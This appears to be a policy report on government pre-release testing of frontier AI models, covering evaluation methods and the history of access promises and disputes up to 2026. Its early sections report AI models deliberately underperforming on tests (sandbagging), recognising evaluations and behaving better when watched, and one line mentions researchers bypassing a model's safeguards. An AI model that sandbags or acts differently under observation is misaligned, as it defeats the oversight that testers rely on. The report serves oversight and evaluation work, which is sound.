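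Training was much better at recovering hidden ability than at identifying which models were sandbagging. Training on one correct worked example of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. But the scores of models that were not sandbagging sometimes rose too, so a rise did not prove that a model had been hiding ability. This ambiguity hardly matters to a government that wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because it needs the higher score either way.

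But the example had to come from the test in question. Training on other tasks didn't work, and neither did training against refusals. A tester therefore needs fine-tuning access and a correct solution, which may not exist for the hardest tasks. Taylor and colleagues also cautioned that models deliberately trained to underperform may be easier to restore to full performance than models that underperform without such training. The contest had only one blue team, so we can't use it to estimate how often testers would fail in general.

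### Models that can tell they are being tested

This problem became hard to ignore with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. AISI found that an early version remarked, without prompting, that it was being tested in 16.6% of AISI's scenarios, compared with 3.5% and 1.6% for two earlier Anthropic models. Apollo Research, using different scenarios, found unambiguous references to being tested in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for an earlier model. Apollo recorded no deception in its tasks, while comparison models had reached rates of up to 12%, but it could not rule out that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests.

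When AISI directly asked the model to distinguish tests from real use, the model did no better than its predecessors. It may have become more likely to mention tests without getting better at recognising them. If so, there is still cause for concern, because the older models may have recognised tests without mentioning it. Anthropic raised the same possibility about its own earlier results.

A tester who can only query a model can't distinguish one that is honest from one that is honest only when watched. Reading the chain of thought helps if the model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing organisation AVERI, brings together evidence that models often don't. Anthropic's probes of Mythos Preview found signs of unspoken test awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned a test in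 0.8%, so a tester reading only the reasoning text would have missed most of this awareness.

Awareness of being tested also affects what models do. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing the passages about being tested raised the rate of covert actions, such as quietly breaking a rule, from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to test awareness in two of its models, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. A tester with only ordinary query access could not run either experiment.

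Apollo Research concluded that outside testers need access to the raw chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning, and versions with reduced safeguards. It also recommended that companies able to reduce a model's awareness of being tested let outsiders do the same. Outsiders should get whatever else the company's own testers used, it argued, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Apollo Research is in the business of testing models and stands to gain from such rules, but the experiments it cites are good evidence that behaviour under test can mislead.

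The equal-access rule looks like the most practical of these proposals because the company has already built the tools and the standard rises as its own methods improve. But the rule would achieve little at a company whose internal testing is shallow.

One response to Apollo's case is to build better tests. Anthropic took its Sonnet 4.5 results mainly as an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic. It argued that the model tended to voice suspicion in setups that a person would also find suspicious, and that less obvious tests consistently did not prompt this. AISI's researchers have since built simulated coding sessions that models could not reliably tell apart from real ones. But a convincing chance to escape from a data centre is harder to simulate, and a tester would still want to check the model's activations to confirm that the simulation had worked.

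Test awareness matters most for tests of how a model tends to behave. A helpful-only model asked to break into a simulated network is less likely to hold back, and Anthropic found no sign of test-aware behaviour when it reviewed a sample from its dangerous-capability tests. But Apollo Research found that Sonnet 4.5 deliberately underperformed after receiving hints that a high score would lead its developers to remove the ability. On present evidence, an institute mainly worried about hacking or biological weapons should probably ask for fine-tuning access first, and one worried about loss of control should ask for access to activations.

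### How long a serious test takes

Under the EU's code, testers need time to design or adapt a test, fix its bugs, run it and analyse the results. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods, though Charnock and colleagues treat this as a requirement. The code was written for companies that sign it and the independent evaluators they bring in, but it is still the clearest published benchmark for a government institute. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) uses the same part of the code to compare the outside testing of eight developers' models.

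The testing window for Sonnet 4.5 fell well short of it. AISI got access on 22 September 2025. Charnock and colleagues say in one passage that outside testers had less than a week, and in another that they had one week. They report one week for Sonnet 4 as well. Anthropic acknowledged that both organisations had supplied their findings on "fairly short notice". AISI called its work preliminary and said it was still making the tests more realistic and rigorous.

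According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with one to three weeks can usually run their existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they can't build new tests around a model's unusual features or repeat tests that went wrong. AISI's sandbagging contest gives a rough idea of what testers can do in a week. Its first phase took 160 person-hours, equivalent to one working week for four people. The testers had prepared their methods beforehand, but they got four of the five models wrong.

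Short windows also limit how much a clean result can prove. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper confidence bound on *p*, which is the highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time. For small *p*, this bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

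After 50 clean runs, then, the true rate could still be about 6%. After 3,000, it could be 0.1%, or a thousand incidents in a million such tasks. In its own testing of Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran about 26,000 prompts with the model's extended reasoning switched on, looking for self-interested deception, and found none. The formula gives an upper limit of about 0.012%, or one in 8,700.

That figure is too optimistic if many of the prompts resembled one another, since 26,000 variations on a few scenarios contain less information than 26,000 different situations. It also doesn't account for attackers, who don't draw prompts at random and can keep reusing one that works.

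A tester can complete thousands of runs when each is a short exchange, but far fewer when each is a long agent task. In one government cyber test, a single run took 42.6 hours. At that rate, one machine could finish only three runs in a seven-day window, and twenty runs in sequence would take more than five weeks.

Testers can save time by doing the runs in parallel. On ten machines, 20 runs take 85.2 hours, about half the week. If the testers then discovered that a misconfigured tool had severely impaired the agent from the start, repeating all 20 runs would bring the total to 170.4 hours, just over the 168 hours in the week, even if the repair took no time. With 20 machines, the first set would finish in 42.6 hours, leaving about five days for repairs, a second attempt and analysis.

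This is why the code also calls for enough computing power to run tests in parallel and repeat them, and for engineers who can find the bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. Without these, even the full 20 business days aren't generous, because a single machine can complete only 15 runs of that length in four weeks. Under the formula, even 20 clean runs would still allow a true rate of about 15%, which is far too high to rule out a rare but serious failure.

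### When the tested version is not the released one

More testing time has a drawback besides delaying the launch, because a tester who starts four weeks early gets a less finished version, and the results may not apply to the released model.

Changes made after testing can cause the results to understate or overstate the risk. If later training improves the model, the test will have understated its ability. If the developer adds a filter, the test will have overstated the risk to the public. A developer might also loosen a filter in the last week because it was blocking too many harmless requests, in which case the test will have overstated how well the released model's safeguards work.

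Anthropic shared late versions of Sonnet 4.5 with outside testers and later compared them with the released model. It found no significant differences in the areas that it or the testers had studied. This is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and changes in other areas would not have shown up.

A model can also behave differently when the software around it changes, even if its parameters don't. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran 60,112 scored trials of six leading models on questions about bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and flattery. The models answered either directly or inside agent software. Two kinds of agent software made little difference on average. A third, which splits a task into pieces and hands them to several copies of the model, lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points.

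Some individual scores shifted more than the average. With the task-splitting software, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on the flattery test and Meta's Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. Much of this may reflect how the tests measure safety. The software often stripped out the multiple-choice options, and changing the question format alone moved scores by about 5 to 20 points. The study did not cover weapons or hacking, but if such simple measures shift this much, a tester can't assume that a result for the bare model will hold for an agent product. Gringras recommended testing each configuration separately.

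In a risk assessment, the code's term "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, those with the fewest safeguards and those in wide use. That definition fits what an institute needs, but it doesn't settle what to do if a model changes during the test.

Another part of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* sets conditions for treating a new model as no riskier than one that has already passed a full assessment. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks relevant to the risk, and must have no known difference in its design or safeguards that would make it more dangerous. Testers could use the same conditions to compare the final version of a model with an early one.

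An institute could spend most of its testing time on the early version, building its tests and finding the bugs, and then repeat a small set of the most informative tests on the final model with the final safeguards. For this to work, the developer has to say exactly which version the institute is testing, list any later changes, and stop changing the model a few days before launch.

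## Was the access promised from 2023 given by the end of 2025?

By the end of 2025, government testers had examined several leading models before release, mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic, but not all the models that ministers had led the public to expect. It is harder to say whether any company broke its word, because the ministers' announcements were firmer than anything the companies had endorsed.

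### Three promises

The first promise came before AISI existed. In his *PM London Tech Week speech* on 12 June 2023, Sunak (2023) said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". The access would help a £100 million government taskforce, which became AISI that November.

Sunak did not say whether access would come before release. "Early" access suggests a model that customers don't have yet, but "priority" access could mean little more than better access to a product already on sale, and the word "or" allowed either. A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) said it was still unclear what type of data the companies had pledged to share.

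The language became more definite at the Bletchley Park summit in November. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced a "landmark agreement" between like-minded governments and AI companies to work together on "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had.

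The text behind the speech, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is vaguer. It is a summary of the session by its British chair, published the same day. The participants included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. They "recognised the importance" of governments and developers collaborating on testing the next generation of models, and accepted that the risks of new models should be rigorously assessed before and after deployment. But no company committed to giving anyone a model. Most of the concrete plans were for the governments, which would invest in testing, develop shared methods and share results with one another.

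A further gap affected AISI in particular. The governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outside evaluations took place for models "developed within their countries", which for most of these companies meant the US government. The chair added that this did not reduce other governments' responsibility to protect their own citizens. Britain therefore had a reason to ask for access, but companies were not obliged to agree.

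The third promise, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, is the most detailed. Companies promised to publish a safety framework, define the level of risk they would consider intolerable and, in the extreme, not deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Others had joined by February 2025, according to the UK Government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

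Companies promised much less about government testing. They said they would assess risks before deployment and consider the results of evaluations by outsiders, such as their home governments, "as appropriate". They also agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments took part in assessing the risks of their models, which a company could do by saying that no government took part.

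The Seoul text defines a company's home government as the government of the country where it is headquartered. Google DeepMind is based in London, but the signatory was Google, which is headquartered in California. So for every American signatory, AISI could qualify only as one of the "other bodies their governments deem appropriate".

None of the three promises specified how long before launch a company had to grant access, which version it had to supply, or what would happen if it refused. They also did not require a company to wait for a government's results before launching. A company could therefore have withheld a model without breaching any published term.

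### Did the companies ever agree to give AISI their models?

British officials understood that the companies had promised access before release. Matt Clifford, who had represented Sunak in preparing the summit, gave the fullest account on 8 November 2023. He told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the companies had agreed to work with governments on testing their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before releasing them (*Oral evidence*, 2023). He expected those models in 2024.

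Michelle Donelan, then science secretary, also told a House of Commons committee that the government had secured a "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing". By the following May, Greg Clark, who chaired the science committee, was describing the agreement in even firmer terms. In UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*, he said that Bletchley had produced an agreement that developers "would submit new models to the AI Safety Institute".

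The companies' own statements were more guarded. In the UK Government's press release on the Bletchley plan, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he was excited to see the institute launch, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic looked forward to "partnering closely" with it. Neither said that his company would provide a model before release. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) said it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

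The argument resurfaced in spring 2024, after a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, reported that companies had failed to keep their commitments. A reader on the forum where it was posted suspected that there had never been a commitment, and that the story had changed as journalists repeated it. One of the newsletter's writers replied that the companies had probably made some kind of verbal agreement and violated its spirit, but that it would be wrong to say they had broken specific written commitments. The reader thought the agreement was probably just the Bletchley session on testing, which contained no specific commitments. The newsletter's writers then revised their opening paragraph to describe the evidence more clearly.

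The best evidence that the companies promised access is that they didn't deny it when reporters asked why they hadn't kept the promise. This isn't conclusive, because a company negotiating access with British officials had an obvious reason not to contradict the prime minister in public.

Clifford also told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the future AISI already had agreements with companies on model access, including "logging-free access", under which the companies would not use the testers' inputs in any future version of a model. Most participants in this argument overlooked this, but it means the companies had accepted some specific terms by November 2023. The critics were right if those agreements also covered unreleased models, but the terms aren't public.

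He also said there was broad agreement that governments should be able to test a model in whatever form the public would get it. Testers should have the chatbot if customers would use a chatbot, the full model if the developer planned to publish the parameters, and the ability to fine-tune if the developer planned to sell fine-tuning. This is a sensible minimum for testing the product, but it wouldn't entitle AISI to a helpful-only version of a closed model.

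Most likely, the companies agreed in conversation to some testing before release, without settling which models or when, and ministers announced this as a finished deal. The AI Security Institute (AISI) later used milder language than Sunak had. In its *Fourth progress report* (2024), AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote that 11 countries and the leading companies had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations".

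### What happened to the first models

The first sign of trouble came in February 2024, when the Financial Times reported complaints from unnamed people familiar with the process (summarised for China Daily in Gale, 2024, *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*). AI companies wanted to know how long AISI's tests would take and what would happen if it found a fault, and they were pressing it to work faster. Sources close to the companies pointed out that they had no legal obligation to change or delay a product because of the results.

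Hogarth answered that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released" and that AISI was putting this into practice. A government spokesperson said testing was already under way and ministers expected developers to act on any risks before launch.

Both sides' statements suggest that companies and AISI were working together by then. But the companies were asking how long the tests would take and what would happen after a bad result, and a completed agreement would have settled both questions. The complaint about speed also makes it harder to blame the companies for every gap. AISI was only three months old and may have caused some of the delay.

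According to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), Politico reported in April that only Google DeepMind had allowed AISI to test a model, Gemini, before release. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reportedly had yet to grant access to unreleased models. These claims rested largely on unnamed sources, and the committee qualified them with "if true".

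The Center for AI Safety said that Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without first giving AISI a chance to test it. Asked for comment, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". That would be an odd comment from a company that had just let AISI test its newest model, though it doesn't confirm that AISI had no access to Claude 3 before release.

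Later accounts sometimes stated Politico's report more firmly or overlooked it. In its 2024 study, the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that three of the four major developers had "failed to provide the requested pre-release access" for their latest models. The study attributed this to recent reporting, so it isn't independent confirmation. Two years later, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described that case as the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of Anthropic's models. That can't be right if Politico's account of Claude 3 was accurate.

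AISI gave its own account on 20 May 2024, saying it had tested "a frontier model before it was deployed", as the chancellor had announced in that year's Budget. It reported "real engagement" from leading companies on pre-deployment testing and promised to share more later, but didn't name the model or its developer. Testing one model is consistent with Politico's report of one cooperative company. The model may well have been Gemini, but nothing AISI published then establishes that. AISI did release results for five models, but all five were already on sale when it tested them in April.

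### The call to name companies that refused

Eight days later, the science committee published its report. Its MPs praised AISI's staff but said that a failure to get unreleased models would undermine the institute's mission. They asked the government to list the models AISI had tested before deployment, describe the tests and summarise the findings. They also asked whether the developers had changed anything, and whether any had declined to make a change AISI requested.

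The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee then asked which models AISI had been unable to get, and why. It said that if any developer had refused access, the government should name the developer and publish the developer's justification. The committee said such a refusal would contravene the "reported agreement" at Bletchley. As its source for that agreement, it cited the chair's statement on safety testing, in which no company undertook to hand over a model.

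After a general election, a new government replied in January 2025. Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, reported that AISI was working with several developers but that the government considered many of the details too commercially sensitive to publish. Another law firm, Wiggin, reported in a summary also titled *Governance of AI* that officials were still working to secure agreements with developers on access before and after deployment. The government was therefore still negotiating at least some of the access that Sunak had announced, fourteen months after the "landmark agreement".

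By refusing to give details, the government protected any companies that hadn't cooperated along with those that had. A developer may have good reason to keep an unreleased model secret, but that reason weakens after launch. By January 2025, the government could have said whether AISI had early access to Claude 3 without revealing anything about Anthropic's future products. Its reply neither confirmed nor corrected Politico's report.

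### Written agreements in America

Companies' first promises to the US government were similarly loose. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would carry out internal and external red-teaming, and eight more joined that September. The British science committee's summary of those commitments mentions sharing information about risks with governments, but not giving them models to test.

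In August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing* announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each memorandum set up a framework for the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, to receive "major new models" from the company before and after public release. This was a clear improvement on Bletchley, because two named companies had signed documents with a named testing body and the documents covered unreleased models.

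The agreements still relied on goodwill. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described them as not legally binding. NIST's announcement also left room for disagreement about what counts as a "major" new model. A company that releases a modest upgrade every two months could argue that none qualifies, even if they add up to a large change over a year.

On 19 November 2024, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a joint evaluation with its American counterpart of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two institutes then jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* records that the model came out on 5 December, and AISI published its account of the evaluation on 18 December.

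These joint tests are the best-documented government tests of unreleased models from this period, since both institutes described them under their own names. They cover two of the three companies that Politico had said were holding back in April. The American agreements may have helped, because both companies had already accepted early government testing at home, and giving AISI access in a joint exercise was a smaller step. Britain and the US had agreed in April 2024 to coordinate their testing.

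In both cases, the joint tests could help the developer before launch. But the public learned the results after the model was on sale, so customers couldn't use them to decide whether to start using it.

### What the counts leave out

In November 2024, AISI said that it had evaluated 16 models in its first year, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the companies that had worked with it to test their most advanced models. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reported that AISI wanted to work with more companies and that promised legislation would make this easier.

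The total of 16 includes the five models in AISI's May report, which were already on sale when AISI tested them. Unless AISI had also tested some of those five before launch, it tested at most 11 of the 16 before release. It had publicly described only two pre-release tests from that first year: those of the unnamed model announced in the Budget and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The true figure is therefore probably between two and 11.

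The later total has the same problem. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in October 2025, Narayan (2025) said that AISI had tested more than 30 models since November 2023, in voluntary collaboration with developers. The tests took place both before and after deployment, but he gave no breakdown. The AI Security Institute repeated the figure at the end of the year. AISI had nearly doubled its total in about a year, which shows that it was busier but not that it received a larger share of new models before customers did.

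### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The clearest documented failure was by Google, the company that had looked best in 2024. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and at first published little about the model's safety testing. When it published fuller results more than a month later, it mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

In an open letter in August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made at Seoul. They complained that it had published safety information too late and had not made clear whether governments had taken part in the testing. They feared that other companies would treat the commitments as optional if Google did.

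Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that AISI and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5. But it told Time magazine that it had given AISI the model only after release. This admission is much stronger evidence than the 2024 reports, which relied on unnamed sources.

The lawmakers had a stronger case on openness than on access. At Seoul, Google had agreed to assess its models before deployment and to explain any role that governments played, but not to let AISI test the models first. Google took months to explain AISI's role, so it was at best slow to keep its promise of explanation. Releasing the model before AISI had seen it did not breach the wording of the Seoul text, though it was plainly at odds with what Sunak had announced at Bletchley.

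Google's answer also shows how little the phrase "tested by AISI" conveys without a date.

### The public record by model

The table lists the models for which a public account indicates whether AISI or CAISI had access before release. AISI tested many other models, according to its totals.

| Model | Release | Government access before release | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed frontier model | Not stated | AISI | AI Security Institute |
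| Gemini, version not stated | Not stated | AISI, reportedly | Politico, as summarised by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee |
| Claude 3 | March 2024 | Reportedly none for AISI | Politico, as summarised by the Center for AI Safety |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | October 2024 | AISI and CAISI | AI Security Institute |
| o1 | December 2024 | AISI and CAISI | NIST |
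| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | None for AISI | Google's statement to Time |
| ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | AISI and CAISI | Burges Salmon |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | AISI | Burges Salmon |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI, for about a week | Anthropic's system card; Charnock and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 | November 2025 | AISI | A question to Narayan in Parliament |

The first two rows may describe the same model. The evidence for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 is also weaker than it looks. A digest by Burges Salmon credits "comprehensive pre-deployment access" for the quality of AISI's and CAISI's work with the companies, but doesn't separate what the testers did before each launch from what they did afterwards.

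That digest gives more detail on the depth of access. For its work on the safeguards of the two OpenAI products, AISI received helpful-only versions and could read the chain of thought of the program that monitors conversations for misuse. OpenAI had reportedly shown AISI no unreleased models in April 2024, but little more than a year later it was giving AISI unusually deep access.

The time allowed for testing did not improve in the same way. AISI had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 2023, Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, largely with its own staff, when it had no serious competitor in chatbots. He expected commercial pressure to make such a long wait much harder for the next model. The two periods aren't directly comparable, because the six months covered all of OpenAI's testing and the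 week was only one outside tester's share.

### Developers with no public record

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and xAI took part in the Bletchley summit and signed the Seoul commitments. By the end of 2025, neither AISI nor CAISI had published a test of an unreleased model from any of them. CAISI had announced only two agreements to receive unreleased models, both in August 2024. It announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

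The lack of a record matters most for Meta and Mistral AI, because both had released open-weight models, which can't be withdrawn after release. It is less surprising for smaller signatories such as Cohere and Naver, because AISI chooses models partly by their estimated risk and few of these companies build frontier models.

Zhipu.ai, the Chinese company now called Z.ai, also signed at Seoul. For Zhipu, the home government in that text is China's, and Clifford had told MPs that China was unlikely ever to join the same testing regime as Western countries. Its signature therefore gave British and American testers little reason to expect early access.

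A missing record doesn't prove that a developer refused access, because AISI could have tested a Meta or xAI model without publishing anything. In January 2026, a parliamentarian asked the government whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release, assuming that Google DeepMind had done so with Gemini 3. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it was testing or had received, citing commercial and security sensitivities.

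This policy leaves much of the disclosure to the companies. A company that cooperated can announce it at launch, as Anthropic did for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but if a company says nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it refused access or AISI kept its tests confidential. Naming the companies that refused, as the science committee proposed, would have let outsiders tell the difference, though it might also have made some companies less willing to start talking to AISI.

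## How did access change in 2026?

At the start of summer 2026, AISI had early access to Anthropic's most capable models. On 1 September, Anthropic released one without giving AISI early access. Three weeks later, unnamed officials said the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. By mid-October, a British minister had announced that AISI would keep its access. In earlier years, the main doubt had been whether companies would do what ministers said they had promised, but in 2026 it also became unclear whether the US government would let them.

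### Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic used the name Mythos for three models in five months, and press reports often confuse them. It announced Mythos Preview in April and gave it to selected organisations through an industry group called Project Glasswing, which grew from 20 members to 150. On 9 June, according to a chronology by the law firm Paul, Weiss, Anthropic released two versions with added guardrails, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 again went to chosen partners, while Fable 5 was available to the public. Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September. ITPro wrote that AISI had received Mythos 5 at its launch in April, but it must have meant Mythos Preview.

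In January, Narayan had refused to give Parliament a running commentary on AISI's tests. Ministers said more about AISI's work after Mythos Preview was announced. A week after the announcement, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, cited AISI's testing of the model in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), which warned companies that AI could now do hacking work that used to require rare expertise. Later that month, Kendall told reporters that many other countries wanted to learn from AISI's work, and that cooperation with countries such as France, Germany and Canada should not be seen as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

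The evidence that AISI had these models before release comes from ministers' statements in Parliament. On 20 May, Narayan told the Commons that AISI had "engaged with" Anthropic before it deployed Mythos, according to Westminster Brief's transcript of the debate, though engagement could mean less than testing. On 16 June, another minister was more definite, telling the House of Lords that AISI and very few others had been able to use "both Mythos and Fable before they were released".

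That is good evidence for Fable 5 but is less precise for Mythos, because the minister could have meant Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 or both. Mythos 5 is the more natural reading, since Anthropic had released it on the same day as Fable 5 and the US government had just restricted the two together.

### Washington arranges a first look for itself

The US government also widened its access during the same months. CAISI had held agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and in May 2026 it announced similar ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI. All five are voluntary, as CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* noted. The new agreements closed part of the gap in CAISI's coverage, at least on paper, though Meta was not among the five companies.

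The White House was meanwhile considering a review process that would give CAISI a smaller role. According to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), the New York Times reported on 4 May that officials were weighing an executive order to give the federal government initial access to new models. Under one option, the National Security Agency (NSA), the director of national intelligence and the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, would oversee the review. A review would not necessarily stop a release. Industry sources told the newspaper that CAISI had been "sidelined".

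President Trump issued the order, number 14409, on 2 June, directing agencies to build a framework by 1 August for companies to voluntarily show the government their most advanced models before release. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* explains how the order divides the work. The NSA runs classified tests to determine which models count as "covered frontier models". The NSA, the Treasury and the country's cybersecurity agency design the access arrangements in consultation with NIST, CAISI's parent. CAISI already had signed agreements and testing experience, but the order gave the leading roles to agencies that work largely in secret.

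A company therefore can't look up the threshold at which the government will want to see its model. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the administration had still not published the framework, more than ten weeks after the deadline. He called the system "de facto" licensing, although the order describes it as voluntary. He also listed as an open question whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. That was the most important question of the year for AISI, and nobody outside the process could answer it from a public text.

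### The export directive of 12 June

Ten days after the order, and three days after Fable 5's release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a directive to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national", quoted in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The directive applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

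Anthropic said in a statement, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026), that the directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and gave no specific details of the government's security concern. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

The Atlantic Council traced the decision to reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. Anthropic replied that other models already on the market could do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate. Relations were already poor. In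 March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries, and the two sides were in litigation. The Commerce Department still had a testing agreement with Anthropic when it restricted the company.

Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July, nineteen days after the directive. In the letter lifting the controls, Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 would go only to approved American organisations. The two sides negotiated these terms in private.

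Taken literally, the directive covered AISI's British staff along with every other foreigner. It isn't clear whether AISI actually lost access for those nineteen days. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that agents running on Mythos 5 took part in cyber tests AISI carried out between 25 and 28 July, so any interruption lasted about six weeks at most.

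This is hard to reconcile with the July terms, which limited Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. Perhaps the government made an exception for AISI, or the terms were aimed at commercial users, or officials had relaxed them by then. In any case, AISI could still get a restricted American model in July, so its exclusion from the next one was probably not an automatic result of the export controls.

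The directive also showed these companies that officials could force the withdrawal of a flagship product within an evening, without publishing their reasons. A company that received a voluntary request from the same government a few weeks later had good reason to take it seriously.

### Mythos 5.1 goes only to American organisations

About a week after the release of Mythos 5.1, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the model to AISI, though comparable American organisations had received it. Unnamed British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeated the FT's statement that AISI had never before been denied a major model before launch. Google's admission that it gave AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro only after release contradicts that statement.

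The exclusion from Mythos 5.1 was in one way more serious than the earlier failure with Gemini 2.5 Pro. AISI could test Gemini 2.5 Pro once it was on sale, but Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to approved partners, so AISI couldn't open an account and test it after release.

The exclusion is well established, because AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged it in a letter that September to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. The two were already corresponding about a meeting with MPs. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained on 7 September that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request for the meeting and had then proposed a date when the MPs would be away. He asked for a reply by 15 September.

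ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes De Zoete as writing that Anthropic had made clear at the release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He said AISI was in daily conversation with Anthropic and other companies, and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes him as writing that AISI's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

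If nobody outside the United States had the model, Anthropic wasn't singling AISI out. De Zoete's last point also sets a lower standard than testing every leading model. AISI could miss one company's model and still learn roughly what the industry could do by testing a rival's similar model.

The Cabinet Office also publicly confirmed the GPT-6 Astra test, which it said took place only the week before. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reported that statement and an exchange in the Commons, where Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about the missing Anthropic model. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to reduce them. His answer, as LBC quoted it, didn't address access.

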